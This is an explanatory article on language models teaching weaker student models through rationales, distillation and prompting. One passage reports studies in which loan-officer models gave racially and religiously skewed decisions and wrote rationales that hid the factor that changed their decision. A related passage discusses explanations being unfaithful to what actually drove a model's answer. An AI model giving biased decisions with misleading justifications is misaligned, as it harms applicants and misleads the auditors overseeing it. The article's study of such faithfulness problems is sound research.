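# Large language models as teachers: explaining to weaker student models

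## What it means for one language model to teach another

A large language model can write out reasons for its answers, and a second model can learn from that text. Researchers call the first model the teacher and the second the student. The student is usually the weaker model, and often a smaller one that costs less to run. Only text passes between them, but "teach" and "learn" can refer to several quite different procedures. The goal can be for the student to do a task better or to predict the teacher's answers more accurately, including its mistakes.

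### What a language model computes

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for", where the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, a program picks one token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. After "all" is added, "the" has a probability of 0.77. This matters for explanations because each token the model produces affects the tokens that come after it.

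A neural network computes the probabilities using its weights, adjustable numbers of which there may be billions. During training, the network predicts the next token in a great many texts, and an algorithm changes the weights to make the right token more likely.

The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers often work with log-probabilities, the logarithms of these probabilities, because logarithms turn the product into a sum. Surprisal is the negative log-probability, so an unlikely token has a high surprisal. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions is the average extra surprisal from predicting with one when the outcomes follow the other.

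Suppose that a teacher gives "reject" a probability of 0.75 and "approve" 0.25, while a student gives each word 0.5. With logarithms to base 2, "approve" has a log-probability of −2 under the teacher, or a surprisal of 2 bits. Under the student its surprisal is 1 bit. If the teacher's distribution is the one that outcomes follow, the KL divergence is

0.75 × log₂(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 × log₂(0.25/0.5) ≈ 0.19 bits.

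It would be zero if the two models agreed exactly. Swapping their roles gives about 0.21 bits, so the order matters.

### Rationales and chains of thought

A rationale is written reasoning or justification that accompanies an answer. When the model writes it before the answer, it is called a chain of thought. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced the term in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave a model a few solved problems and varied how much of the solution they showed. In one problem, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The ordinary prompt gave only the answer, 11, while the chain-of-thought prompt also explained that 2 cans of 3 make 6 and that 5 + 6 = 11. They then asked the model about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. With the ordinary prompt, the model answered 27. With the chain-of-thought prompt,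 it worked through the steps and answered 9, which is correct. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, chain-of-thought prompting more than doubled the success rate of the largest GPT and PaLM models of the day.

Wei and colleagues tested whether some of that improvement came simply from having more relevant text. When they put the reasoning after the answer, the models did about as well as with no reasoning at all. Replacing the reasoning with a string of dots, which gave the model extra tokens but no content, did not help either. These results fit the way the models generate text. A model computes its answer from the text that comes before it, so reasoning can affect the answer only if it comes first.

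A rationale written after the answer is a post-hoc explanation, and one written before it is a chain of thought. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, collected both from the same models by changing only the instruction. They told the models either to answer and then justify the answer from the passage, or to reason step by step and then answer. Neither order guarantees a faithful explanation, meaning one that reflects how the model reached its answer. A chain of thought feeds into the answer, but the model may also have used something the chain leaves out.

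In 2022, chain-of-thought prompting helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Wei and colleagues found that smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains of thought and scored worse than when they answered directly. That was one good reason to let a large model supply the reasoning for a small one. This has since changed, and Jurafsky and Martin describe modern models as trained to produce such chains by default.

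### Learning by fine-tuning and learning from the prompt

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a chosen set of examples, which changes its weights. Prompting puts the material in the model's input and leaves the weights unchanged. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the 175-billion-parameter model GPT-3, contrasted the two methods. Fine-tuning typically took thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples for each task. GPT-3 could often pick up a task from 10 to 100 examples in its prompt, although the best fine-tuned systems still did better on many tasks.

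As Jurafsky and Martin point out, a model loses what it learned from its prompt when the conversation ends. Fine-tuning leaves a lasting change, but a model may be able to do surprisingly little with facts it learns that way. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts through fine-tuning and in its prompt. One set described fictional celebrities, always giving the name before the description. When given a description and asked for the name, the fine-tuned model scored near zero, while the model with the whole dataset in its prompt was nearly perfect.

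The gap was sometimes narrower. Fine-tuned models could make some reversals when the facts belonged to a larger connected body of knowledge, and on the hardest test, about categories for which the data contained a single fact, having the data in the prompt gave hardly any advantage. Lampinen and colleagues narrowed the gap by having a model read the training data in its prompt and write out rephrasings and inferences, which they added to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model then often matched or beat the one that had the facts in its prompt. The experiment tested factual inferences and had no teacher tailoring material to a student, but it suggests why written-out reasoning can be better training material than the facts it starts from.

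### Three places where an explanation can reach the student

An explanation can be part of the student's training data. In rationale distillation, a teacher writes rationales for many problems and developers fine-tune the student on them. The student then works without the teacher, so the teacher only has to write the rationales once.

The teacher's explanation can also be included in the student's prompt as a worked example, like the sum about Roger's tennis balls. In *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?* (Saha, Hase and Bansal, 2023), a teacher model picked some problems and explained them. The explained problems went into the student's prompt, and the student had to answer different problems without further help. A higher score on those new problems is evidence that the student learned something from the examples, though not necessarily the reasoning. Jurafsky and Martin note that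 even examples with wrong answers can improve a model's performance, apparently because examples mainly show the task and the form the answer should take.

A teacher can also explain the same problem that the student is trying to solve, which is called an intervention. In the version Saha and colleagues tested, the student normally wrote its own reasoning and then its answer. When the teacher intervened, its explanation replaced the student's reasoning, and the student wrote only the answer. The danger is leakage, where the explanation gives away the answer. A full solution to a GSM8K problem ends with the answer, so the teacher gave only the first step as a hint. For two other sets of questions, the researchers read up to 100 explanations to check that none stated the answer.

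### Doing the task or predicting the teacher

Saha and colleagues separate two objectives in earlier teacher–student experiments: helping the student perform the task, and helping it simulate the teacher, which means predicting the teacher's own answers. For example, a bank might use a language model to classify loan applications. The bank's rule is to approve anyone whose monthly debt payments are less than 40% of their monthly income. The model mostly follows this rule, but it rejects every self-employed applicant, even those who meet the rule.

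Now a baker with her own shop applies. She earns $5,000 a month and pays $1,000 of it towards debts, which is 20%. The correct answer is "approve" and the model's answer is "reject". This model is the teacher, and there are two explanations that a student might receive:

- Divide monthly debt payments by monthly income and approve if the result is under 40%. Where the income comes from makes no difference.
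- The model rejects self-employed applicants, even when their debts are small.

With the first explanation, a student can classify the baker and the next self-employed plumber correctly, but it would wrongly predict that the teacher will approve them. The second explanation lets the student predict both rejections, but it doesn't show how to judge an application properly, and a student that took it for the bank's rule would copy the mistake. The teacher is right on most applications, so judging correctly and predicting the teacher usually require the same answer, but they require different answers for the baker.

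Real models show similar patterns. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2025) varied the applicant's race and credit score in real loan applications. The models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants.

A student also can't count on the teacher's written reasoning to reveal such a pattern. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to act as loan officers and changed one feature of an application at a time. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When changing the applicant's religion flipped its decision, it cited religion as a reason in only 12.4% of responses. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated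 the debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one and a tolerable weakness in the other. A student that studied those rationales would read a lot about debt ratios but almost nothing about religion, which had changed the outcome.

Each aim has its own measure. For the task, the comparison is with the true answer:

Task gain = (share of the student's answers that are correct, with explanations) − (share that are correct, without explanations)

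For prediction, the comparison is with whatever the teacher answered. The share of cases in which the student's prediction matches the teacher's answer is the simulation accuracy, and

Simulation gain = (simulation accuracy with explanations) − (simulation accuracy without explanations)

If explanations raise the number of loans that a student classifies correctly from 70 in 100 to 82, the task gain is 12 percentage points. If they raise the number of the teacher's decisions that the student predicts correctly from 75 in 100 to 90, the simulation gain is 15 points. The baker's application counts towards the first measure if the student outputs "approve" and towards the second if it outputs "reject". Both formulas subtract a baseline to exclude agreement that the explanations did not cause. A student may already match the teacher on most applications because both handle the easy ones correctly.

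The second formula does not include the true answer. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, illustrate this with a graduate admissions committee. A future applicant who studies past decisions wants to know whom the committee will admit, which is separate from whom it should admit. In their method, a student model trains on the teacher's past answers and explanations, then predicts new answers without explanations. Other researchers skip the training and use a predictor, a model that reads the explanation in its prompt. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, show the predictor a question and the teacher's answer, with or without the explanation, and have it predict the teacher's answer to a related question. A changed or related version of a question is called a counterfactual question. For the baker, it might be whether the model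 would still reject her if she earned the same income working for someone else.

Task gain matters most to people who build small capable models. Very large models are expensive to run, which Jurafsky and Martin give as one reason developers often train a smaller model for longer instead. Explanations from a large model are another way to improve a small one. For this purpose the teacher's errors are harmful, and a developer would want to filter them out.

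Simulation gain matters to people who need to know what a model will do, such as the bank's auditors or researchers who work on the oversight of AI systems. Often, the most important thing for them to learn about is the model's errors. There is usually no record of why a model gave an answer, so they can't check an explanation against one, a difficulty that builders of small models mostly avoid. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) instead tests what an explanation predicts. Gemma-3-27B had misdescribed a short piece of code, giving the range of a random number as 2 to 9 when it was 2 to 11. The proposed explanation was that the parameter names "max" and "min" had caused the error, in which case neutral names should remove it. The model made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses with the original names and in 1 of 30 with the parameters renamed "a" and "b".

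## Training a student on a teacher's written reasoning

Rationale distillation is now a common way to make small reasoning models, and it often improves the student. It is less clear whether the meaning of the reasoning helps, because some students did about as well when researchers shuffled the rationales or filled them with false steps.

### Generating, filtering and fine-tuning

A developer starts with a set of questions and their correct answers. The teacher answers each question with a chain of thought, often several times, and a program discards every solution whose final answer is wrong. The developer then fine-tunes the student on the remaining solutions, training it to reproduce the teacher's reasoning and answer when given the question.

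Fine-tuning works by reducing a number called the loss. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *HEAL*, write it as one part for the reasoning and one for the answer. For a question q, a rationale r with tokens r₁, r₂, … and an answer with tokens a₁, a₂, …,

Loss = −Σₜ log P(rₜ | q, r₁ … rₜ₋₁) − Σₖ log P(aₖ | q, r, a₁ … aₖ₋₁)

Here P is the probability the student assigns to a token given everything before it. The first sum is the total surprisal of the teacher's reasoning, and the second is the surprisal of the answer given that reasoning.

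The reasoning usually makes up most of the loss because it is longer than the answer. Suppose the rationale about Roger's tennis balls has 30 tokens, the answer has one, and the student gives every token a probability of 0.5. The rationale then adds 30 bits to the loss and the answer adds 1. Most of the training therefore pushes the student towards the teacher's wording rather than directly towards the answer.

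### The first results

Two groups published versions of this procedure in December 2022, when only very large models gained anything from chain-of-thought prompting. *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason* (Magister et al., 2022) used Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, to teach T5 XXL, an older Google model with 11 billion. Trained on the answers to GSM8K's school math problems, T5 solved 8.11% of the test. Trained on PaLM's chains of thought, it solved 21.99%, slightly more than with the human-written solutions that come with the dataset (19.94%). PaLM itself solved 56.9%. Many of the student's remaining mistakes were in arithmetic, and its score rose to 38.21% when a program recalculated each equation it wrote.

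Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, told a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 to think step by step and trained much smaller GPT-3 models on the rationales it wrote. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, a student with 6.7 billion parameters scored 15% after training on answers and 33% after training on rationales. Sampling 64 different rationales for each question raised the latter score to 53%. On questions about dates, the student scored 84% with eight rationales per question, above its teacher's 74%. But on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the student scored 76% after training on answers and only 57% after training on rationales.

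A student that must write its reasoning first can talk itself into a wrong answer, and the extra text costs time and money. In May 2023, Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, avoided both problems by treating the rationale and the answer, which they call the label, as two tasks. A prefix on the question tells the student which of the two to write, and the loss is

Loss = label loss + λ × rationale loss

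where λ sets how much the rationale counts. The student never conditions its answer on a rationale. In use, it goes straight to the answer.

Hsieh and colleagues compared the two designs using a T5 model with 220 million parameters. On ANLI, where the model must judge whether one sentence follows from another, training on labels alone gave 43.58% accuracy, training on the rationale and label as one sequence gave 43.50%, and training on them as two tasks gave 49.58%. A 770-million-parameter T5 trained on the two tasks with 80% of the ANLI data beat PaLM, which is about 700 times larger. The comparison was somewhat uneven, since PaLM had only about ten worked examples in its prompt, but it showed that a specialised student could do the task with far less computation. The results also raised the question of why writing rationales in training had improved a model that wrote none when it answered.

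### Right answers with wrong reasoning

The filter checks only the final answer. Ho and colleagues read the teacher's solutions to the date questions and found faulty reasoning in 27.6% of those with correct final answers. The questions are multiple-choice, so faulty reasoning can still lead to the right option.

They then removed the faulty solutions by hand. The 6.7-billion-parameter student scored 50.45% after training on a random 123 of the 170 solutions, 54.95% after training on the 123 sound ones, and 60.36% after training on all 170. Sound solutions seem to have helped more than the same number of mixed ones, but adding the 47 flawed solutions raised the score further. The test had only 111 questions, so each of these two gains amounts to five or six answers.

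Filtering also removes the hardest questions, because the teacher may never solve them. Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B 64 attempts at each problem from AIME 2025, an American mathematics contest. Every attempt failed on about 13% of the hard problems. One remedy is to show the teacher the answer before it writes, which Magister and colleagues found raised the share of GSM8K problems for which PaLM wrote a usable chain from 59.98% to 79.37%. Most of the improvement came from chains in which PaLM corrected a single wrong or missing step.

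A teacher that already has the answer can also work backwards from it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a rationale that notes the reference answer is 36 and concludes that the answer is 36. In their method, the teacher starts without a hint and gets one near the early step where its uncertainty jumps. They then discard the repaired solutions that look most like shortcuts, for instance the top 20%. Even a good rationale of this kind is somewhat like a post-hoc explanation, although the student will learn to write it before the answer.

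Filtering can also let a bias through. Suppose the bank distils its loan model, which rejects every self-employed applicant. The filter drops the applications from the baker and every other self-employed applicant who meets the rule, because the teacher got them wrong. The self-employed applicants who remain all had too much debt. Every rationale in the training data may be correct, but every self-employed person in it is rejected, and the student could learn the teacher's mistake from that pattern alone.

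### Long traces from DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes a long monologue before it answers, often stopping to reconsider or check a step. Researchers usually call this text a reasoning trace. DeepSeek trained R1 largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and becomes more likely to produce those that earn a reward. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the tasks had outcomes a program could verify. A first version, R1-Zero, learned to check its own work through this training, but its traces were hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek added example data and further training stages to fix these problems.

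DeepSeek then used R1 as a teacher, fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples that R1 had generated (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that about 600,000 of these were reasoning problems and the rest covered tasks such as writing and role-play. For a small model, learning from R1's reasoning traces worked better than finding good reasoning by trial and error. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, while a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained directly with large-scale reinforcement learning scored 47.0%, according to the same paper.

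Training on rationales does not always improve recent models. The T5 and GPT-3 students of 2022 could hardly do the tasks beforehand, whereas current small models have already trained on a great deal of reasoning. In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) fine-tuned six Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on rationales for mathematics problems. In most configurations, the students scored lower than before fine-tuning. Earlier studies had compared distilled students only with one another, so their results could not have shown this decline. Distillation usually helped on 15 other tasks, which were chosen because the students trailed the teachers by more than 30 percentage points on average.

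### Scoring the student's own text

In all these experiments, the student trains on text that the teacher wrote, so it always continues from the teacher's steps. When it works alone, it has to continue from its own steps, including the bad ones. On-policy distillation instead trains the student on text that it wrote itself. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a model's current way of choosing what to do next.

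The student writes a solution. The teacher then computes the probability it would have given each token in the solution, given the tokens before it. Training makes a token more likely if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely if the teacher gave it a lower one.

Suppose the student gives "reject" and "approve" a probability of 0.5 each, and the teacher gives them 0.75 and 0.25. If the student writes "approve", the score is log₂ 0.25 − log₂ 0.5 = −1. If it writes "reject", the score is log₂ 0.75 − log₂ 0.5 ≈ 0.58. The student writes each word half the time, so the average score is about −0.21. The negative of this average is the KL divergence between the two models, averaged over the student's choices instead of the teacher's, and training moves it towards zero.

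Here the teacher scores each token the student writes and gives no written rationale. If the student writes that 2 cans of 3 tennis balls make 5, the token "5" gets a very low score, which shows exactly where the error is. In some versions the student also gets the teacher's probabilities for the alternatives, which would favour "6". But the teacher never explains that the problem calls for multiplication, or why. The student may still learn to multiply correctly after enough of these scores.

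The method needs the teacher's token probabilities, which Kajitsuka and colleagues point out are often unavailable for proprietary models. Models from different families also divide text into different tokens, which makes their probabilities hard to compare. Training on written rationales avoids both problems, whether or not the rationales explain anything.

### Moving and shuffling the rationale

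Early results suggested that students learn the form of a solution more readily than a general method. Magister and colleagues trained T5 to join the last letters of two words. When tested on three words, it scored 0%, while PaLM, prompted with examples, scored 94.8%. Ho and colleagues found that many of their training and test questions shared a template. When they tested the student only on templates absent from its training data, its score fell from 60% to 49% on the date questions and from 34% to 21% on MultiArith. It still outscored a student that was only prompted, so some of what it had learned carried over to new templates.

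Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, tested this by altering the rationales themselves. The teacher, Mistral-7B-Instruct, received each question with its correct answer and wrote a rationale. The students were GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B, all small even for 2024. One question asked whether a nerd or a bodybuilder could probably pitch a baseball faster, and the rationale was that bodybuilders are usually stronger, which could help them throw faster. The researchers placed such rationales before or after the answer, shuffled their tokens, or cut them to the 15 tokens that most affected a model's answer. These are the scores on CommonsenseQA, where guessing gives 20%:

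| Training text | GPT-2 | Phi-1.5 | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 63.1 | 67.8 | 68.5 |
| Rationale, then answer | 67.2 | 70.8 | 70.6 |
| Shuffled rationale, then answer | 34.6 | 19.4 | 25.8 |
| Answer, then rationale | 70.9 | 72.6 | 72.6 |
| Answer, then shuffled rationale | 69.6 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
| Answer, then 15 key tokens | 71.3 | 74.8 | 73.9 |
| Answer, then 15 words similar to the answer | 63.8 | 67.9 | 69.1 |

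Students did best when the rationale came after the answer, where they couldn't use it to work anything out. The same was true on two other sets of questions. Wei and colleagues had found that reasoning after the answer did nothing in prompting, but fine-tuning, unlike prompting, changes the weights. A student that has to predict "strength" and "throw" after a question about baseball may come to process the question differently, and that change remains when it writes only the answer. Wadhwa and colleagues do not claim to have established the mechanism, but they did rule out the simplest explanation, that any related words would help, since 15 words close in meaning to the answer gave almost no benefit.

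Shuffling the words of a rationale made little difference when the rationale came after the answer, but it lowered scores enormously when the rationale came first. A student trained on shuffled text followed by an answer learns to write shuffled text and then has to answer from it. GPT-2 fell to roughly half its normal score, and Phi-1.5 fell to the level of guessing. So a rationale can help in two ways. It can be an extra training signal, for which a set of relevant words in any order is enough, or it can be text that the student learns to write and continue from, which has to be coherent. R1's students depend on rationales of the coherent kind. The test questions were short commonsense ones, with rationales of about 36 tokens. A student can pick an answer like "bodybuilder" in one step, but it can't do a long calculation that way.

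### Traces with false steps

Shuffling destroys a rationale's grammar along with its meaning. To separate the two, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, kept the sentences intact but made them false. One question lists the jobs of a man named Morus Hasratyan and asks where else he worked while he was at Haigazian University. The correct trace identifies the question type, here one about events during the same period, and quotes the relevant fact, that he worked at the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. The false trace has the same structure but names the wrong type and quotes an irrelevant job. Both end with the correct answer. The researchers trained students on correct traces, false traces or answers alone, for three sets of questions. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

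| Questions and student | Answers only | Correct traces | False traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

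Correct traces beat false ones in four rows and lost in three. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that correct traces do not reliably lead to correct answers, and the table supports this. It is weaker evidence about why traces help when they do, because in five of the seven rows the student did better without traces than with correct ones. The clear exception is Qwen on MARCO, a set of real search queries. Correct traces raised its score by 22.9 points and false ones by 16.9, about three quarters as much. The student may have mostly learned to write something that looked like a trace and then answer in the expected format.

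The same research group found a similar pattern in models that had no earlier training on language. As Bhambri and colleagues summarise it, Valmeekam, Stechly and others trained new networks to solve mazes, using the step-by-step record of a search algorithm as the trace. The validity of a trace was only loosely related to the correctness of the solution, and swapping the traces did little harm to accuracy. Trace length also did not track how much computation a maze required. A maze solver is very different from a language model learning from a teacher, but a search record has an exact meaning, so researchers can check every step.

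### What remains in the student's weights

*Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) looks for the effect of long traces inside the student. To get teachers that differed in how much they visibly think, the researchers averaged the weights of a reasoning model and a related model that answers briefly, in different proportions. As the brief model's share grows, the mixed teacher's solutions get shorter, and at some point it almost entirely stops writing a monologue. The researchers made three such series of teachers and trained three students on each. The students all had about a billion parameters or fewer, and within a series they all trained on the same mathematics problems.

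They fine-tuned with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small, separate set of changes. In each layer they compared the 16 main directions of those changes. Students of the teachers that still wrote monologues shared 5 to 8 of the 16, and students of the later teachers largely lacked them. The researchers then deleted the shared directions from students of the pure reasoning model. On average, words of hesitation such as "wait" fell from 22.0 to 0.6 per 1,000 words, and responses shrank from 4,820 tokens to 1,075. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 13.9% to 24.7%, at least partly because the students now finished their answers instead of repeating themselves.

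Adding the directions at double strength to students of the brief model brought the hesitation back, but most of the students could no longer finish their responses. In two of the three series, they completed only about 0.1% of them.

Kim and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish where reasoning is stored. In some combinations, deleting random directions from the same update removed nearly as much of the hesitation as deleting the shared ones, so the shared directions may simply contain most of what the student had learned. More importantly, distillation had not improved these students. Before any training they averaged 26.9%, higher than every edited version. The experiment shows that a small student can absorb the style of a long trace without giving better answers. It is unclear whether style and accuracy would separate as easily in a student like DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model,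 which did benefit from distillation.

### Whether a trace is an explanation

Calling a trace an explanation suggests that its content accounts for the answer and that a student improves because it learns that content. A higher score after distillation does not by itself establish either claim. Qwen got most of its improvement on MARCO from traces that cited the wrong facts, and GPT-2 learned as much from 15 shuffled words as from a whole argument. Kambhampati and colleagues argue against describing such intermediate text as reasoning at all.

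That seems too strong for arithmetic. When Magister and colleagues had a program redo the sums in T5's chains of thought, the share of correct answers rose from 22% to 38%. The program only followed the equations that T5 had written, so many of them must have been the right ones for the problems. T5 had learned to set up calculations that it couldn't carry out. On those problems at least, the content of the student's text helped produce the correct answer.

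The bAbI experiment gives a better reason for caution. After training on correct traces, the students answered 94% of the questions correctly but identified the right supporting facts only 25% of the time. Someone who read the students' traces to find out why they had answered as they did would usually get the wrong facts. Traces that work well for training can also be unhelpful to human readers. Bhambri and colleagues also trained students on R1's traces, on summaries of them and on their own rule-based correct traces. R1's traces gave the highest accuracy for every student but one, and the rule-based traces gave the lowest. When 100 people rated the texts, each reading only one kind, the order was reversed. Asked whether the reasoning helped them understand why the model had reached its conclusion, readers gave R1's traces 3.3 out of 5 and the rule-based ones 4.9.

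## Why the strongest model is not always the best teacher

Experiments since 2025 have found that small models trained on a teacher's written reasoning often do better when the teacher is not the model that solves the most problems. A correct rationale can still be a poor one for a particular student to imitate. Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice.

### Correct steps that a student can't reproduce

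*Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) distinguishes between correct and reachable traces. A trace is correct if it leads to the right answer, and reachable if the student could plausibly have written each step, given the steps before it. When the teacher's style is far from the student's, a student working alone drifts a little at every step until, over a long chain, it reaches points unlike anything in its training data.

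Small errors in following a teacher's method add up quickly. If a student has a 0.99 probability of reproducing each step well enough to continue, and can't recover from a bad step, it would finish a 20-step solution 82% of the time but a 300-step solution only 5% of the time. With a probability of 0.999 per step, a student would finish the 300-step solution 74% of the time. Real students sometimes recover, so these figures exaggerate the problem, but the same long trace could still suit the second student and be nearly useless to the first.

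Short reasoning isn't always easier to copy. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) describes a student trained on the output of Kimi-K3, a strong model that reasons briefly. On a question governed by a set of persona rules, the student was as brief as its teacher but couldn't work through the rules in so little text, and its response failed. Another student, trained on a Qwen model's output, used 408 tokens to go through the rules one by one, including the relevant one.

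### Small students and long reasoning

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, measured the effect of a student's size. They fine-tuned ten Qwen and Llama models on solutions to 7,500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. In one comparison, the student learned either from the long reasoning of QwQ-32B-Preview or from the short solutions of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. In the other, both teachers wrote ordinary solutions, but one had 72 billion parameters and the other had 3 billion. These are the Qwen2.5 students' average scores on five mathematics tests:

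| Student | Long reasoning | Short reasoning | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Students with 3 billion parameters (3B) or fewer did better with short reasoning, and larger ones did better with long reasoning. The Llama students followed the same pattern, though the difference for the 3B one was only 0.6 points, about one question on the smallest test. Li and colleagues call this the small model learnability gap. The evidence that smaller teachers are better for small students is weaker. Only the three smallest students did better with the 3B teacher, by 0.8 to 3.5 points, and both 3B students did slightly better with the 72B teacher.

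Li and colleagues conjecture that small students lack knowledge of the subject. A long trace may use a theorem in passing, and a student that hasn't learned the theorem can learn little from that step except its wording. They compared two students with 1.5 billion parameters, one of which had specialised in mathematics. The specialist lost much less from long reasoning and gained more from the large teacher. But a model trained on a lot of mathematics is also more familiar with mathematical writing, so the comparison can't separate knowledge from familiarity with the style. Training does change style, since the tokens whose ranking shifted most after fine-tuning were mainly words like "wait", "But" and "Let".

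Lan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MI-Distillation*, found a similar crossover on a 500-problem version of MATH. Short reasoning traces were better for Qwen2.5 students with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and long ones were slightly better at 7 billion. Long traces also produced larger gradients, the changes to the weights computed from each example, and the difference grew with student size. In the 3- and 7-billion-parameter students, the gradients from long traces were also concentrated in fewer directions. Lan and colleagues take this to mean that a larger student can turn a wordy trace into one coherent adjustment. The measurements fit that account but don't show that the concentration causes the better scores.

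### Eleven teachers and five students

A student's size alone doesn't determine which teacher suits it. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (January 2026), Yang, Lai and colleagues had 11 reasoning models each solve the same 5,000 mathematics problems, then trained five students on each teacher's traces. They repeated every pairing three times with fresh traces. The table gives average scores on four mathematics tests for four of the students after training with each of five teachers. The last column gives the teacher's own score.

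| Teacher | Qwen-3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Teacher itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 77.1 | 28.1 | 47.3 | 29.6 | 91.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.7 | 15.2 | 40.7 | 22.9 | 88.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 77.4 | 27.1 | 52.0 | 33.0 | 85.2 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 74.6 | 26.5 | 52.0 | 34.2 | 82.5 |
| Qwen-3-4B-Thinking | 76.8 | 28.2 | 51.8 | 33.3 | 87.3 |

Qwen-2.5-7B scored 47.3 when taught by the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and 51.8 when taught by a 4-billion-parameter model, which is smaller than the student. R1 was the third-best of the 11 teachers for Qwen-3-14B and the second-best for the Llama student, but only the seventh-best for Qwen-2.5-7B and Qwen-2.5-3B. Across all the pairings, a teacher's parameter count was almost useless for predicting how well its students would do, and the teacher's own score was not much more useful.

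Fit between teacher and student explains only part of this. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus and GPT-OSS-120B were the two worst teachers for all five students, so some traces seem to be poor training material in general. The 4B teacher is small but not weak, scoring 87.3 to R1's 91.1, so the table is better evidence against choosing a teacher by its size than against choosing a capable one.

### Surprising tokens that still rank high

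Training 55 students to find the best pairings takes a lot of compute, so a developer would like to judge a trace before training on it. An obvious method is to keep the traces to which the student assigns the highest probability, but these would teach little, even though they would be easy to imitate. The loss on each token is its surprisal, so a passage the student would almost certainly have written anyway produces almost no loss and hardly changes the weights.

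Yang and colleagues compared six teachers in detail for the student model Qwen-2.5-7B. Magistral-Small wrote the traces with the lowest average surprisal, 0.55 per token, and its student scored 47.6. Qwen-3-8B's traces had a higher surprisal, 0.65, but its student scored 52.0. GPT-OSS-20B's traces were much less familiar, with a surprisal of 1.36, and its student scored 42.7.

To tell useful surprises from useless ones, they add the token's rank, its position when all the tokens in the vocabulary are sorted by the probability the student gives them:

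rank of a token = 1 + number of tokens to which the student gives a higher probability

A token in the teacher's trace to which the student assigns a probability of 0.04 can rank high or low among the student's choices. If one alternative has a probability of 0.9 and the others are close to zero, the token ranks second. If twelve alternatives have 0.08 each, it ranks thirteenth. Its surprisal is 3.2 in both cases (using natural logarithms). Yang and colleagues argue that good traces contain many tokens like the one in the first case, which are improbable enough to teach the student something but close to what it already does.

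Dividing a token's rank by its surprisal gives a low number for such tokens. Averaging these ratios over a trace doesn't work, however. A token with a probability of 0.9999 has rank 1 and a surprisal of about 0.0001, so its ratio is about 10,000, and a few such tokens swamp the rest. Yang and colleagues therefore weight each token's ratio by its surprisal. For ranks r₁, r₂, … and surprisals s₁, s₂, …, the surprisals in the numerator cancel:

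Σ sₖ(rₖ/sₖ) / Σ sₖ = Σ rₖ / Σ sₖ

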